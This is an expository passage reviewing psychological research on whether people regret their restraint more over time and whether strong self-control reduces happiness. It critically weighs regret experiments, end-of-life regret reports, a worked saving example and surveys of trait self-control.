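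Their written reasons differed too. More than half of those judging the old choice mentioned things like life, fun or memories, compared with 10% of those judging yesterday's. References to money and financial responsibility were more common for yesterday's choice (37%) than for the old one (9%).

The second study offered a real prize. Each of 122 students entered a lottery for either a $30 drugstore voucher or a year's subscription to a guide to local nightlife. Some first predicted which choice they would regret more after a certain time:

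| Prompt before choosing | Share choosing the nightlife guide |
|---|---|
| Regret in ten years | 68% |
| Regret tomorrow | 34% |
| Regret at some unspecified time | 38% |
| None | 40% |

Thinking ten years ahead seems to have doubled the guide's appeal, compared with thinking about tomorrow. But those two groups had only 31 and 32 students, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 57 percentage points. No one asked the students ten years later which prize they wished they had chosen.

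In the third study, the students who had recalled choosing work or pleasure could take either $5 or four Swiss chocolate truffles as a reward for taking part. Of those who had recalled choosing work, 67% took the truffles if the choice was at least five years old, and 38% if it was from the previous week. Only 10% of those who had recalled a recent pleasure took them. Remembering past restraint may encourage people to treat themselves even when the new choice is unrelated to the old one. However, the difference between old and recent work (12 of 18 students against 8 of 21) is statistically significant only by a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

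Keinan and Kivetz then studied real purchases by 57 students and employees taking a bus from a university to a shopping mall. On the bus, the shoppers imagined choosing between an expensive item of clothing that they loved and a cheaper one that was just as useful. One group predicted which purchase they would regret more the next day, and the other predicted which they would regret more in ten years. After five hours at the mall, they listed what they had bought. Two judges who did not know the purpose of the study classed 22% of purchases as pleasurable in the ten-year group and 5% in the next-day group. The shoppers themselves said that 43% of purchases in the ten-year group and 26% in the next-day group were things they wanted but did not need. Judging from the reported statistics, the researchers treated each purchase as a separate observation even though many came from the same shopper,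 which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

In the last experiment, three days before the 2005 Thanksgiving weekend, students predicted how they would feel about the weekend either the next week, in 40 years or at an unspecified time. Afterwards, 74 of the 94 students reported what they had bought. The 40-year group spent $134 on average, the next-week group $93 and the unspecified group $63. Only the difference between the 40-year and unspecified groups was statistically significant. Judges also classed more of the 40-year group's purchases as pleasurable (57%, compared with 31% and 35%).

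The two field experiments show that thinking for a few minutes about regret in the distant future can affect what people buy hours or days later. Nobody checked whether the shoppers were still glad of their purchases a year later, so the experiments do not show that the purchases were good. Advertisers could use the same prompt to sell people things they would never have missed, and Keinan acknowledges in Harvard Magazine that companies could exploit it.

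Another researcher, Kastner (2014), repeated the lottery study online with a drugstore voucher and a voucher for concert tickets in *Let Your Older Self Decide*, a psychology thesis at the University of Vienna. The results partly support the original findings. People who thought about regret in ten years chose the concert more often than people who received no prompt. But they did not choose it significantly more often than people who thought about regret in one day, the comparison that showed the largest difference in the original study. The ten-year group also rated the concert as more attractive than both other groups did, but this difference was again significant only in a one-sided test.

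In the thesis, Kastner analysed only 81 of 145 recruits, about 20 in each group. The others hadn't finished, had taken part twice or, judging by their answers, didn't seem to be trying. Kastner also discarded a second sample, tested in a laboratory, because the answers seemed inconsistent. These exclusions may have been sensible, but with so few people left, different choices could have changed the result.

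In the thesis, thinking ten years ahead made the concert more attractive to people mainly concerned with meeting obligations and avoiding losses, but had little effect on those keener to pursue gains. If the finding holds up, the prompt to think ahead mainly affects people who are likely to be too cautious, which fits the idea of hyperopia well. However, the comparison among the cautious people involved only 15 participants.

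### Actions and inactions

In 1994, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Husted Medvec reported that people's recent regrets are mostly about things they did, while their long-term regrets are mostly about things they failed to do. An article on the website Silicon Canals gives figures from one of their studies, which had only 32 participants. When participants considered the recent past, 53% were more troubled by an action than by an inaction, but when they considered their whole lives, 84% were more troubled by an inaction.

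Indulging usually means doing something, such as buying a coat, and restraint usually means not doing it. The change in regret over restraint might therefore be just one case of a wider pattern in how regret over action and inaction changes with time, with no special role for guilt or pleasure.

Kivetz and Keinan tried to separate the two explanations. In most of their studies, both options were actions, such as working and going to a party. If only the difference between actions and inactions mattered, regret over both should fall with time, but regret over working rose. In the winter-break study, both sets of regrets were about inactions, such as not travelling and not studying, so both should have grown. But regret over not studying was weaker when students thought about the earlier break. Similarly, students who looked ahead to Thanksgiving expected their regret over not enjoying themselves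 to be stronger in 40 years than next week, and their regret over not working to be weaker.

The first argument is weaker than the second, because a person who worked through a party did something, but they probably regret not going. Keinan and Kivetz also considered whether people might see indulgence as an action because it breaks a norm, and restraint as an inaction because it is normal. They therefore used several situations, such as national holidays, in which a preliminary survey found that people regard indulging as normal. The winter-break result does not depend on whether people label work and parties as actions or inactions, so it is the best evidence that the content of a regret matters as well as its form.

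The wider pattern has replicated only in part. Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of Gilovich and Medvec's studies in 2022 with 988 Americans. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Three of the four designs produced the original pattern, though with weaker effects. The fourth, in which people recalled real decisions and rated their regret, did not. Yeung and Feldman suspected that part of the problem was the ambiguity of "action", which can mean either doing something or changing something. Someone who stays in a dull job, for example, is acting in the first sense but not the second.

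Richardson and Gilovich (2023) tested the pattern again in a field study, *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*. The title describes the result as a replication, though not an independent one, since Gilovich was one of the two psychologists who had proposed the pattern.

Other evidence suggests that people may think of missed chances more often without feeling worse about them. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* reports a survey in which adults described regrets from their whole lives. More of these regrets concerned inactions than actions, as Gilovich and Medvec would predict, but people regretted their actions slightly more intensely. The survey found no evidence that regret over inactions had grown with time or that regret over actions had faded. This is a problem for any theory that time itself strengthens regret, including the theory that missing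 out accumulates.

In 1995, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman questioned how much long-term regrets hurt. He argued that regret over a recent action is a "hot" emotion, close to anger at oneself, whereas regret over a chance missed long ago is usually wistful. People may dwell on what might have been without suffering much, and may even enjoy it. Gilovich and Medvec thought some of these regrets were painful.

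In 1998 the three published a joint paper, *Varieties of Regret: A Debate and Partial Resolution*, whose findings partly supported each side. According to The Medical Republic's *Regrets, we've had a few*, actions more often lead to hot emotions such as anger and embarrassment, while missed opportunities lead either to wistful emotions such as nostalgia or to despair, which includes helplessness and sorrow.

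Kivetz and Keinan use Kahneman's distinction in their theory, treating guilt as a hot feeling and missing out as a wistful one. This makes their results easier to believe but less alarming. Someone who feels wistful at 60 about a winter spent in the library may be much less unhappy than they were at 20, when they felt guilty about a party. The studies' ratings cannot show whether this is so, because a 4 for guilt and a 4 for missing out may not be equally unpleasant.

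### Indulgences that people go on regretting

Guilt may not fade after every indulgence. Keinan and Kivetz distinguish lapses from dilemmas. In a lapse, a person knows which option is better and gives in anyway, for example by watching television late into the night. The guilt may last a long time, and the person would not have missed much by going to bed. In a dilemma, the indulgence has real value, and it is unclear which option is better. Keinan and Kivetz studied dilemmas, and say their results may not apply to addiction or to indulgence that people repeat often.

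The limitation is reasonable, but it excludes the cases that most worry traditional theorists of self-control. A study of cake, cruises and winter breaks will not capture the regrets of a smoker with lung disease or a gambler who has lost a house. A lapse is also hard to tell from a dilemma in advance. If people learn which one they faced only from what they later regret, the distinction cannot help them choose.

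After interviewing participants, Keinan suspected that the reversal does not apply to overachievers who have lost the ability to enjoy leisure, or to people so devoted to pleasure that they have no responsible decisions to regret. If so, the most extreme workaholics might report no regret, and a survey of regrets would miss the people who had restrained themselves most. Keinan advises everyone else to think about the long term, which may not always favour pleasure. In Harvard Magazine, Keinan says that someone who expects to wish in ten years that they had finished a project on time should probably finish it.

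Research on how people think about distant events points to similar exceptions. Psychologists had generally found that distance encourages people to think abstractly, and that abstract thinking helps them resist temptation, but the hyperopia studies imply that abstract thinking should make people more indulgent. Meyers-Levy, Zhu and Mehta (2014), in *When Does a Higher Construal Level Increase or Decrease Indulgence?*, tried to reconcile the two and found that the effect depended on how much people were focusing on themselves. Taking a long view may therefore make some people more indulgent and others less so.

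People's biggest regrets do not suggest that most of them worked too hard. *What we regret most . . . and why* combined 11 studies that ranked regrets by area of life. Education came first, followed by career, romance, parenting, the self and leisure. Regrets about career could be about working too much or too little, and regrets about parenting could come from spending too many evenings at work. But most people who regret their education presumably wish they had got more of it or worked harder at it. In the winter-break study, by contrast, the wish to have studied more was weaker for the earlier break. The difference may be one of scale, since several idle years are much more likely than an idle fortnight to keep someone from getting a degree.

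## Whether looking back shows what was good for a person

Some people regret their restraint more as the years pass, but that does not prove they were hyperopic. Their regret may be a poor guide to their considered interests. The argument that it is a good guide runs as follows:

1. Late in life, people regret having worked too hard and enjoyed themselves too little.
2. By then they are better informed than when they made their choices, and they can see their life as a whole.
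3. What people want for themselves when they are better informed and can see their whole life shows what their considered interests are.
4. Their considered interests therefore favoured less restraint.

The argument sounds most persuasive when the person looking back is about to die. The philosopher Neil Levy describes the idea that imminent death might help people see past petty squabbles and the pursuit of money and status to what makes a life worthwhile.

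### What people regret at the end of life

The best-known evidence is a list by Bronnie Ware, who cared for patients in their last three to 12 weeks, after they had gone home to die. In AARP's *5 Top Regrets of the Dying*, Ware writes that patients most often wished they had lived as they wanted, not as others expected. They also wished they had worked less hard, expressed their feelings, kept in touch with friends and let themselves be happier. Every man Ware nursed regretted working so hard. Some women did too, though many came from a generation in which women had not been breadwinners.

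Only the regret about work is clearly about restraint. Someone who lived as others expected may have joined the family firm when they wanted to travel, but they may equally have given up medical school to marry young. Ware's patients were also asked what they regretted or would do differently, which invites regrets, and the article gives no numbers. Mindful's *Nurse Reveals Top 5 Regrets of the Dying* shows that Ware's book on the subject is partly a memoir. Researchers still cite it, for example in *Existential Suffering in Palliative Care*.

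The economist Robin Hanson doubts that dying people have such regrets unless someone asks for them. In *Deathbed Regret Is Far*, Hanson reports that his wife, a hospice social worker for ten years, could not recall any of some 5,000 patients volunteering a general regret about their life. She asked open questions, and patients told her what they were proud of, apologized to particular people, or said they were sorry that they would never see Europe. This is one person's memory, reported by a husband who was arguing for this view, and patients may tell a carer who stays for weeks things they would not tell a social worker. But it suggests that Ware's question helped produce the answers.

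Hanson also suspects that some regrets are disguised boasts. People who say they worked too hard are also saying how much they sacrificed for their families, like job applicants who give perfectionism as their main fault.

There is little systematic research. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Jerks, Zombie Robots, and Other Philosophical Misadventures*, describes searching a database of psychology articles for work on death and regret. The closest match he found was a 2005 article about elderly East Germans, who most regretted having been victims of war, something they had not chosen.

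Ent and Gergis (2020), in *The most common end-of-life reflections*, asked 124 hospice and palliative nurses to list up to five reflections they often heard from patients. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What do dying people really talk about at the end of life?* (2018), half the nurses mentioned concern for loved ones, 42% mentioned regrets and 36% mentioned gratitude. Some of the regrets were about working too much. But 29% mentioned concerns about legacy, which included some patients' wishes that they had achieved more. Ent thinks patients' worries about money suggest that some wished they had worked more, or at least managed their money better. These percentages are shares of nurses, so they do not show how many patients had regrets. Ent concedes that it would have been better to ask patients themselves, but says privacy rules make them harder to reach.

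Studies of older people in general do not clearly support the argument either. In *Life satisfaction, regret, and death reflection among older adults in Turkey*, more than half of those interviewed traced their deepest regrets to missed opportunities, such as leaving school, marrying early or managing money badly. A systematic review, *The relationship between life regrets and well-being*, found that younger adults report more regrets about leisure, and older adults more about family and religion. If people realized late in life that they should have had more fun, one would expect older adults to report more regrets about leisure. Findings were mixed on whether regrets about work are more common among the old or the young, and several studies found that regrets become less intense in old age.

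But regrets about family can also be regrets about putting duty or work first. *Perspectives on existential loneliness* quotes a man in palliative care who used to give his mother money, or pay for her to travel, when he felt guilty about her. She wanted him to sit at the kitchen table and talk for half an hour, which he had considered a waste of time.

The nearness of death may also affect which regrets people admit to. Rudert, Reutner and colleagues (2015), in *An Unscathed Past in the Face of Death*, asked 83 Americans to write about either their own death or dental pain, then say which of 16 common regrets applied to them. Those who wrote about death chose 6.4 on average, and the others chose 8.1. Thinking about death also reduced the number of regrets in two further experiments. Rudert and colleagues believe that people reminded of death protect their self-esteem by putting their past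 in a better light. The participants in the first experiment were 36 on average and had thought about death for only a few minutes, so dying people may react differently. But if they react the same way, their silence about regrets is weak evidence that they have none.

Some people clearly regret working too hard, but nobody has shown that most people do, or that such regrets outnumber regrets about doing too little.

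### What people know when they look back

Older people know things they could not have known when they were young. Dana Howard's *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret* discusses patients with recurrent lymphoma who agreed to high-dose chemotherapy and a stem-cell transplant because death seemed the only alternative. Afterwards, a significant number said they would not agree to it again. Most had probably had chemotherapy before, but they could not have imagined how much worse this would be. Similarly, someone of 80 may know what decades of overwork are like, when at 30 they could only guess.

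Yet people can also forget what they once knew. Before treatment, the patients cared most about survival, and their other concerns returned only later. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about advice from the dying. Someone of 40 who tells people to follow their dreams and not worry about money looks like a hypocrite unless they take the risk themselves. A dying grandfather can give the same advice without taking any risk, and he may have forgotten how frightening it would have been to give up a steady job.

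Hindsight bias, the tendency to see what happened as having been obvious all along, makes this worse. Schwitzgebel argues that people too easily regret what they gave up to prove something to themselves or to avoid a danger. Someone who worked for years to find out whether they could succeed in business may later think that of course they would have succeeded, and someone who saved in case they lost their income may think that of course they would have been fine, but neither could have known this at the time.

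Hindsight therefore helps to show whether a choice was wise only when it improves a person's estimate of what each option was worth, for example by revealing how exhausting a job was or how much a friend mattered. It also reveals which risks came true, but that is mostly a matter of luck. Being informed should not be taken to mean knowing the future, because everyone's considered interests would then favour buying the winning lottery ticket.

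Howard gives the example of selling a lottery ticket for $20 when it has a 0.001% chance of winning $1 million. The ticket is worth $10 on average, so this is a good sale. If the ticket then wins, Howard thinks the seller is right to regret selling it even though the sale was not a mistake. If so, a regret can be reasonable without being evidence of a bad decision.

The view from old age is also less complete than it seems. Hanson points out that dying people are often in pain and muddled. Even healthy people see their past differently as their circumstances change, and at 80 they can remember their whole life but still judge it mainly by their current needs. *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent* (White, 2017) describes someone who stays late to finish an article. This seems wise when it leads to a prestigious fellowship, and foolish later if relationships have suffered. White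 thinks such shifts may be a strength of regret, since people notice different things at different times. If so, the view from 80 is one of several that a person should consider.

### Attachment, changed values and memory

Even when someone is well informed and tries to be fair to every period of their life, their feelings about the past may depend on what they chose. In a 2009 essay, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it". A teenager who has a child will love that child and be glad she did not wait. Her gladness is reasonable, but it does not show that having a child so young was the better choice, because it comes from an attachment that the choice created.

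The philosopher R. Jay Wallace describes a wider pattern he calls the affirmation dynamic. People deeply attached to something in their lives may come to affirm whatever made it possible, including things they would otherwise regret. A lawyer who met their spouse during years of late nights at the office may be unable to regret those nights, even if the hours made them ill. A lack of regret is therefore poor evidence that restraint did no harm.

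Park, Larkina and Smith (2021), in *Perceived Accomplishment in Later Life*, found in a survey of older Americans that those who had favoured family over work early in life were more likely to list family matters among their accomplishments. They may have come to value what they chose, or they may simply have accomplished more at home.

Howard suggests that regret may deserve more trust than gladness. People adapt to their circumstances and avoid blaming themselves, so if many consistently regret a choice, something is probably seriously wrong with it. Howard adds that psychologists have not studied this difference much.

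Attachment may still bias comparisons between restraint and indulgence. Someone who travelled at 25 may have friends and stories from the trip, whereas someone who stayed home and saved has a larger bank balance, and few people are attached to a bank balance the way they are to a friend. The traveller may therefore find it easier to be glad about their choice, even if the savings did just as much good.

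Regret may also show only that the rejected option had some value. White uses the philosopher Carla Bagnoli's example of Jackie, who is equally talented at modern dance and architecture, is equally drawn to both, and will feel some regret whichever career she chooses. Howard makes the same point about buying and renting a home, which are both expensive and worrying. The regrets of people who worked too hard are therefore informative only when compared with those of people who worked less.

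People's values also change. McQueen (2017), in *When Should we Regret?*, argues that people should not regret a decision if their own values and the information available to them supported it at the time. In one example, Kim, a successful investment banker of 48, wishes she had been an environmental activist. She enjoyed finance when she was younger and thought it worthwhile, so McQueen says she may have good reason to change jobs but should not regret her career. Joe, by contrast, wanted to study music but chose physics to please his parents. His regret is appropriate because he went against his own wishes.

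McQueen asks when people should reproach themselves, which is a different question from what was good for them. Kim may have no reason to reproach herself and still have missed a better life. People who have always put duty first also pass McQueen's test too easily, since almost any sacrifice they make will fit their values at the time.

White discusses such a person, the butler Stevens in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens refuses to consider a relationship with his colleague Miss Kenton because he thinks it improper for a butler. Years later she admits to having imagined the life they might have shared, and his heart breaks. White uses the case to show that regret can reveal what a person valued without knowing it. If that is right, Stevens has discovered what he valued when he was younger, not just changed his mind. We can't easily be sure, because a lonely old man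 might feel the same about a woman he had cared for much less.

White contrasts Stevens with Emily, a doctoral student who expects to regret leaving her studies but then doesn't regret it. Her case is a reason for caution about the experiments on regret over restraint, because many of them asked people only to predict what they or others would feel.

Prediction is especially difficult when a choice will change the person making it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people cannot know what it is like until they have it and if it changes what they care about. Having a child is a standard example, and starting a demanding career may be another. McQueen thinks people facing such choices should ignore the possibility of regret, because they cannot know whether they will feel it. Howard disagrees, arguing that hearing about others' regret can remind people that their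 priorities may change in ways they cannot foresee, though it cannot settle what they should do. An ambitious 25-year-old who hears older lawyers regret their long hours has a reason to keep some friendships going, even if the law is still the right career.

Looking back can also mislead people because they do not remember an experience by adding up its moments. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, although it involved more pain in total. The milder ending seems to have improved their memory of the whole trial.

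People may make the same mistake when they look back on a whole life. Thirty years without money worries may leave few memories, while a friend's wedding missed for work remains vivid. Years of being slightly too tired may also fade, so memory does not always make indulgence look better. Regret can also distort memory. McQueen warns that Kim may come to believe she never enjoyed being a banker, though she did.

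### A saver who never fell ill

Suppose someone of 50 puts money aside in case of serious illness instead of spending it on travel. At 80, still healthy, they wish they had travelled. Say the travel would have been worth 10 units of satisfaction. If the illness comes, the savings will spare them hardship worth 60. If it does not, the money will be worth only 2, because they will be too old to do much with it. With p as the chance of illness, saving is worth

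60 × p + 2 × (1 − p)

If p is 0.2, this comes to 12 + 1.6 = 13.6, so saving is better than travelling. It remains better as long as the chance of illness is above about 14%.

Suppose that 100 people in this position all save. All of them have chosen well, but about 80 will stay healthy and end up with 2 instead of 10. They will probably wish they had travelled. The other 20 or so will each be better off by 50, which more than makes up for the losses of the rest. Some of those 20 will have died before 80, so an interviewer who asks healthy 80-year-olds about thrift will miss many of the people saving helped most.

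The calculation leaves out the comfort of knowing for 30 years that illness would not mean poverty. Including that comfort would make saving look even better. Saving might look worse if the saver kept worrying no matter how much they had.

McQueen would tell the saver to resist the regret. Howard could accept it as reasonable, like regret over the winning ticket, without calling the saving a mistake. On both views, the regret is not evidence of hyperopia.

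With other figures, saving could have been the wrong choice. If the saver could have known at 50 that the chance of illness was only 5%, saving would have been worth 3 + 1.9 = 4.9, and travelling would have been the better choice, even for the few who fell ill and were glad of the money. Saving more could also have been wrong if the first sum was already enough to cover the illness and the saver then put away a second sum of the same size. The second sum would be worth only 2 whether or not they fell ill, so they should have spent it.

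The same person at 80 may therefore be right to regret only part of their thrift. To tell which part, they have to remember how likely and expensive the illness seemed at 50, and hindsight makes that difficult.

### When regret is good evidence

Regret is more trustworthy when it concerns something a person did many times. One illness that never comes is little evidence about the risk. But suppose someone cancels 20 weekends away, each time because they think there is a one-in-five chance of an emergency at work, and no emergency ever happens. If their estimate was right and the weekends were independent, the chance of this was 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so they were probably too cautious.

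Regret is also easier to foresee when the same choice has repeatedly led to it. McQueen accepts that people who always regret overeating have a reason not to overeat tonight. By the same reasoning, people who always regret cancelling their holidays have a reason to take the next one.

Hindsight is also more useful when the person can still see what they would have given up by choosing differently. Schwitzgebel prefers the wisdom of 40-year-olds, who look both backwards and forwards, to that of the dying. Someone of 45 who has worked four days a week for ten years, has a smaller pension because of it and would do it again gives better evidence than someone of 85 who wishes they had done the same. Older people can still judge a sacrifice that would have been small and obvious. The man who would not sit with his mother knows what half an hour of his time was worth, although he may regret the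 choice more for her sake than for his own.

Regret is the strongest evidence of what was good for a person when they also wanted the same thing beforehand. Joe wanted to study music before he went to university and still wishes he had. Someone might also plan a month ahead to go to a concert, stay in to work on the night and wish years later that they had gone. They made the plan before they knew how anything would turn out, so neither hindsight nor a change in values explains why they wanted to go. A diary or a series of cancelled bookings is better evidence of such a plan than memory, which may have changed to fit the regret. Stevens's regret is weaker evidence than Joe's because he never let himself make such a plan and so has no record of one, though he may still be right about what he lost.

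## Whether people with strong self-control are less happy

Regret depends on memory, but excessive restraint should also affect how people feel now. If hyperopia is common and harmful, the most self-controlled people should be less happy than those with somewhat less self-control. Psychologists have looked for this pattern using questionnaires on trait self-control and have found hardly any sign of it.

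### Self-control and mood

*Yes, But Are They Happy* (Hofmann, Luhmann and colleagues, 2014) tested the "Puritan hypothesis" that people with strong self-control miss many pleasures but take satisfaction in their achievements and moral rectitude. If so, they should be in a worse mood from day to day but more satisfied with their lives as a whole.

In an online survey, 414 adults rated 13 statements such as "I am good at resisting temptation". People who scored higher on self-control were more satisfied with life (a correlation of 0.24) and reported more positive emotion (0.27) and less negative emotion (−0.35). These correlations are modest. Self-control statistically accounts for only about 6% of the variation in life satisfaction, so many disciplined people could still be unhappy.

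People may misremember their moods, so the researchers also sent 205 adults seven smartphone prompts a day for a week. Participants rated their mood when they had a current or recent desire. Even at these times, self-control correlated with better mood (0.30).

In another of their studies, which is more relevant to hyperopia, 234 adults each described three recurring conflicts between their goals. For each goal, they rated how good or bad it was, how much they had pursued it in the past week, and how much they ideally would. Hofmann and colleagues subtracted the ideal from the actual, so a positive score meant that someone had favoured the "better" goal more than they wanted to. The average was −0.75 for people with low self-control and −0.27 for people with high self-control, so even the second group thought, on average, that they gave in slightly too often.

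That counts against the idea that most people with strong self-control are hyperopic, although a minority could have positive scores despite the average. Someone who feels guilty about leisure may also set a stricter ideal than their considered interests call for. In the 29% of conflicts where people rated both goals as equally good, self-control made no difference to how close they came to their ideal. Self-control may therefore do little to help a parent choosing between work and family.

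### The search for a turning point

Happiness could rise with self-control for most people and still fall among those with the most. Aristotle thought that virtues lie between deficiency and excess, and Grant and Schwartz (2011), in *Too Much Of A Good Thing*, argued that many good traits do become harmful beyond some level. On a graph, the pattern would look like an upside-down U. Researchers usually test for it with an equation like this:

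well-being = a + b × s + c × s²

Here s is how far a person's self-control is above or below average, in standard deviations. If b is positive and c is negative, well-being peaks at s = −b/(2c). With b = 0.3 and c = −0.05, for example, the peak is 3 standard deviations above average. The benefits of self-control would shrink as it increased, but only about one person in 740 would have too much if scores followed a bell curve.

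Wiese, Tay and colleagues (2017), in *Too much of a good thing*, looked for such a peak in six studies with more than 5,300 participants. Four of the samples were American school pupils, whose teachers also rated their self-control. The others were 320 undergraduates and the 205 adults from the smartphone study. The researchers found no inverted U in any sample after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

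Without that correction, one result looked like an inverted U. For nine minutes, 300 pupils could do tedious exercises, such as simple subtraction, or watch videos and play games. Beyond a certain point, pupils who spent more time on the exercises reported less positive emotion in their lives. The researchers ran 70 regressions in their first five studies, so they could expect three or four false positives, and they put little weight on this result. But this task was their only measure of whether people actually gave up fun for dull work, and overall, pupils who worked longer were no happier than those who worked less.

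The participants' ages are another limitation. A 12-year-old has had little time to miss holidays or neglect friends, so the harm from hyperopia might not show yet.

*Engaging in prosocial behavior explains how high self-control relates to more life satisfaction* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2019) included working adults and used a stricter test. The researchers fitted one straight line to the data for people below a certain level of self-control and another to the data for people above it. If the relationship were an inverted U, the second line would slope downwards. The table shows how much life satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, changed with each extra point of self-control on a five-point scale.

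| Chinese sample | Lower self-control | Higher self-control |
|---|---|---|
| 1,009 adolescents | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 2,620 university students | 0.52 | 0.28 (not significant) |
| 500 employees | 0.53 | 0.94 |

The benefits levelled off among adolescents and perhaps among students, but not among employees, who had the most opportunity to overwork. *When More Is Not Always Better* (Rusu, Rusu and Delcea, 2026) also reports shrinking benefits among 149 women in Romania who were pregnant for the first time. Wiese and colleagues do cite one finding of harm, from a 2016 study of conscientiousness, a broader trait that includes self-control. People with abnormally high levels of conscientiousness had more obsessive-compulsive tendencies and lower well-being.

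These surveys do not establish that self-control makes people happy, because happiness may also make self-control easier. Khoo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Well, Functioning Well*, surveyed 377 workers in an Asian country three times, six months apart, and 1,299 American workers three times, a month apart. Dolan (2025) reports in *New psychology research flips the script on happiness and self-control* that people who felt better than usual tended to have more self-control at the next survey, but more self-control did not predict feeling better later. Jia cautions that self-control as a stable trait may still contribute to happiness in the long run. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal associations of self-control with subjective well-being and psychological well-being*, suggest from data on adolescents that it does, by helping people meet their psychological needs and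 feel true to themselves. But if happiness does strengthen self-control, disciplined people could be happier than average even if some of their restraint made them less happy.

### Indulging when little is at stake

Disciplined people may also be happier because they choose good moments to enjoy themselves. Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, tested this by pooling four sets of diary data, in which 559 people made 32,049 reports. The reports covered how strongly a desire conflicted with a personal goal, how far the person acted on the desire, and their mood. Going out with friends, for example, conflicts strongly with a student's goals the night before an exam but may not conflict with them at all once exams are over.

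The researchers calculated how weak each person's conflicts typically were and called this conflict minimization. They cannot tell from their data whether people avoid temptation on purpose, as the name suggests. They also calculated how much more each person acted on desires when conflict was low than when it was high, and called this strategic indulgence. Suppose one person's indulgence averages 80 out of 100 when there is no conflict and 30 when conflict is strong, while another's averages 55 in both cases. If the two situations are equally common, both people indulge equally overall, but only the first does so strategically.

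People with more self-control reported weaker conflicts between their desires and goals, and they indulged more strategically. They acted more on desires that did not conflict with their goals, but were not significantly less likely to act on conflicting ones. This is close to the opposite of the stereotype that self-controlled people are joyless. Wenzel and colleagues also cite research on students at an American-style university, where high achievers were just as likely as others to attend big sporting events and made up for it by studying more on other days.

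Weaker conflict and strategic indulgence were both associated with better mood, measured as the balance of positive over negative emotion. In the researchers' statistical model, each explained part of the link between self-control and mood. Weaker conflict explained more (0.06, compared with 0.02 for strategic indulgence), and the 95% confidence interval for strategic indulgence (0.001 to 0.06) only just excluded zero.

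The evidence on strategic indulgence is also weaker in other ways. The researchers had already explored two of the datasets before they registered their plans, and in those two the association between strategic indulgence and self-control was 0.32. In the two new datasets it was 0.11 and not statistically significant, perhaps because these contained far fewer reports. In the two datasets that measured positive and negative emotion separately, strategic indulgence went with less negative emotion but not with more positive emotion. One of these measured only guilt and regret as negative emotions, which people have little reason to feel after a harmless treat. The benefit may therefore be less guilt rather than more pleasure.

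The model also cannot show what caused what. The researchers measured conflict, indulgence and mood over the same period, so strategic indulgence may improve people's mood, or a good mood may make their desires seem less threatening to their goals. An undemanding job could produce both weak conflicts and good moods.

Another problem in applying these results to hyperopia is that the participants themselves judged whether a desire conflicted with a goal. A hyperopic person may feel such a conflict about every free evening, even when they have no deadline. If they stay in to work, the refusal will look sensible in their diary. People who refuse almost everything can also get the same strategic-indulgence score as people who refuse almost nothing, since neither group adjusts to circumstances. The model accounted for how much people indulged overall, but it could not be used to identify which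 refusals were mistakes.

### The capacity for pleasure

People who choose a good moment to relax may still not enjoy it. The psychologists Daniela Becker and Katharina Bernecker developed a questionnaire to measure hedonic capacity, their term for how well people manage to enjoy pleasant activities. *The Ability to Pursue Hedonic Goals* (Becker and Bernecker, 2018) summarizes four studies in which hedonic capacity did not overlap significantly with trait self-control. It was related to life satisfaction and to whether thoughts about work or chores intruded while people relaxed in a laboratory.

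Bernecker and Becker published a fuller account in 2021. Wenzel and colleagues, who include Bernecker, say that hedonic capacity benefits well-being about as much as self-control does. If the two are separate skills, a person can have strong self-control but little hedonic capacity. Such a person might finish their work in time for a holiday and then think about email on the beach. In later research by Bernecker and colleagues, people with more self-control found what they did in unexpected free time more meaningful than other people did, but no more pleasurable.

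Hyperopia concerns what people choose and hedonic capacity concerns how much they enjoy it, but how much they would enjoy something affects whether they should choose it. If worries about work would spoil a concert for someone, as lasting guilt can, staying in might be the better choice that night, although they would do better still if they could stop worrying. Advising them to go out more may not help much by itself.

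### Ego-control and resilience

The usual questionnaires mostly measure whether people succeed in resisting temptation and pursuing their goals, not whether they can stop doing so. Someone who works hard when it matters and someone who can never take a day off may both agree that they have "iron self-discipline". That would fit Haws and Poynor's finding that hyperopia is distinct from high self-control.

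Wiese and colleagues suggest that perfectionism and obsessive-compulsive tendencies may even indicate a lack of self-control, because people with these tendencies regulate themselves when there is no temptation to resist. Vosgerau and colleagues take a similar view of hyperopia. This definition of self-control is reasonable, but it makes having too much nearly impossible, so a study that uses it cannot show that rigid restraint is harmless.

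How people restrain themselves may also matter. *Unraveling the Relationship Between Trait Self-Control and Subjective Well-Being* (Nielsen, Gwozdz and De Ridder, 2019) surveyed 4,036 adults in Germany, Poland, Sweden and the United States. Well-being was higher among people who were good at directing their attention or who tended to rethink situations, but lower among those who relied on inhibiting their impulses. However, answers to the inhibition questions were not very consistent with one another (their reliability was 0.53, and researchers usually want at least 0.7). The review *Can self-control make you happy* (2024) likewise emphasizes dealing with conflicts early and forming useful routines.

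The psychologists Jack Block and Jeanne Block separated two traits instead of treating more control as better. Ego-control is how much a person typically holds back their impulses, ranging from undercontrol to overcontrol. Ego-resiliency is the ability to adjust that level to the situation, for instance by concentrating before an exam and relaxing at a party. Hyperopia looks like high ego-control with low resiliency, while Wenzel and colleagues' strategic indulgence looks more like resiliency. According to *Psychometric validation of the Ego-undercontrol scale in Chinese college students* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), undercontrolled people tend towards problems such as aggression, and overcontrolled people towards problems such as depression. Some clinical disorders involve extreme overcontrol.

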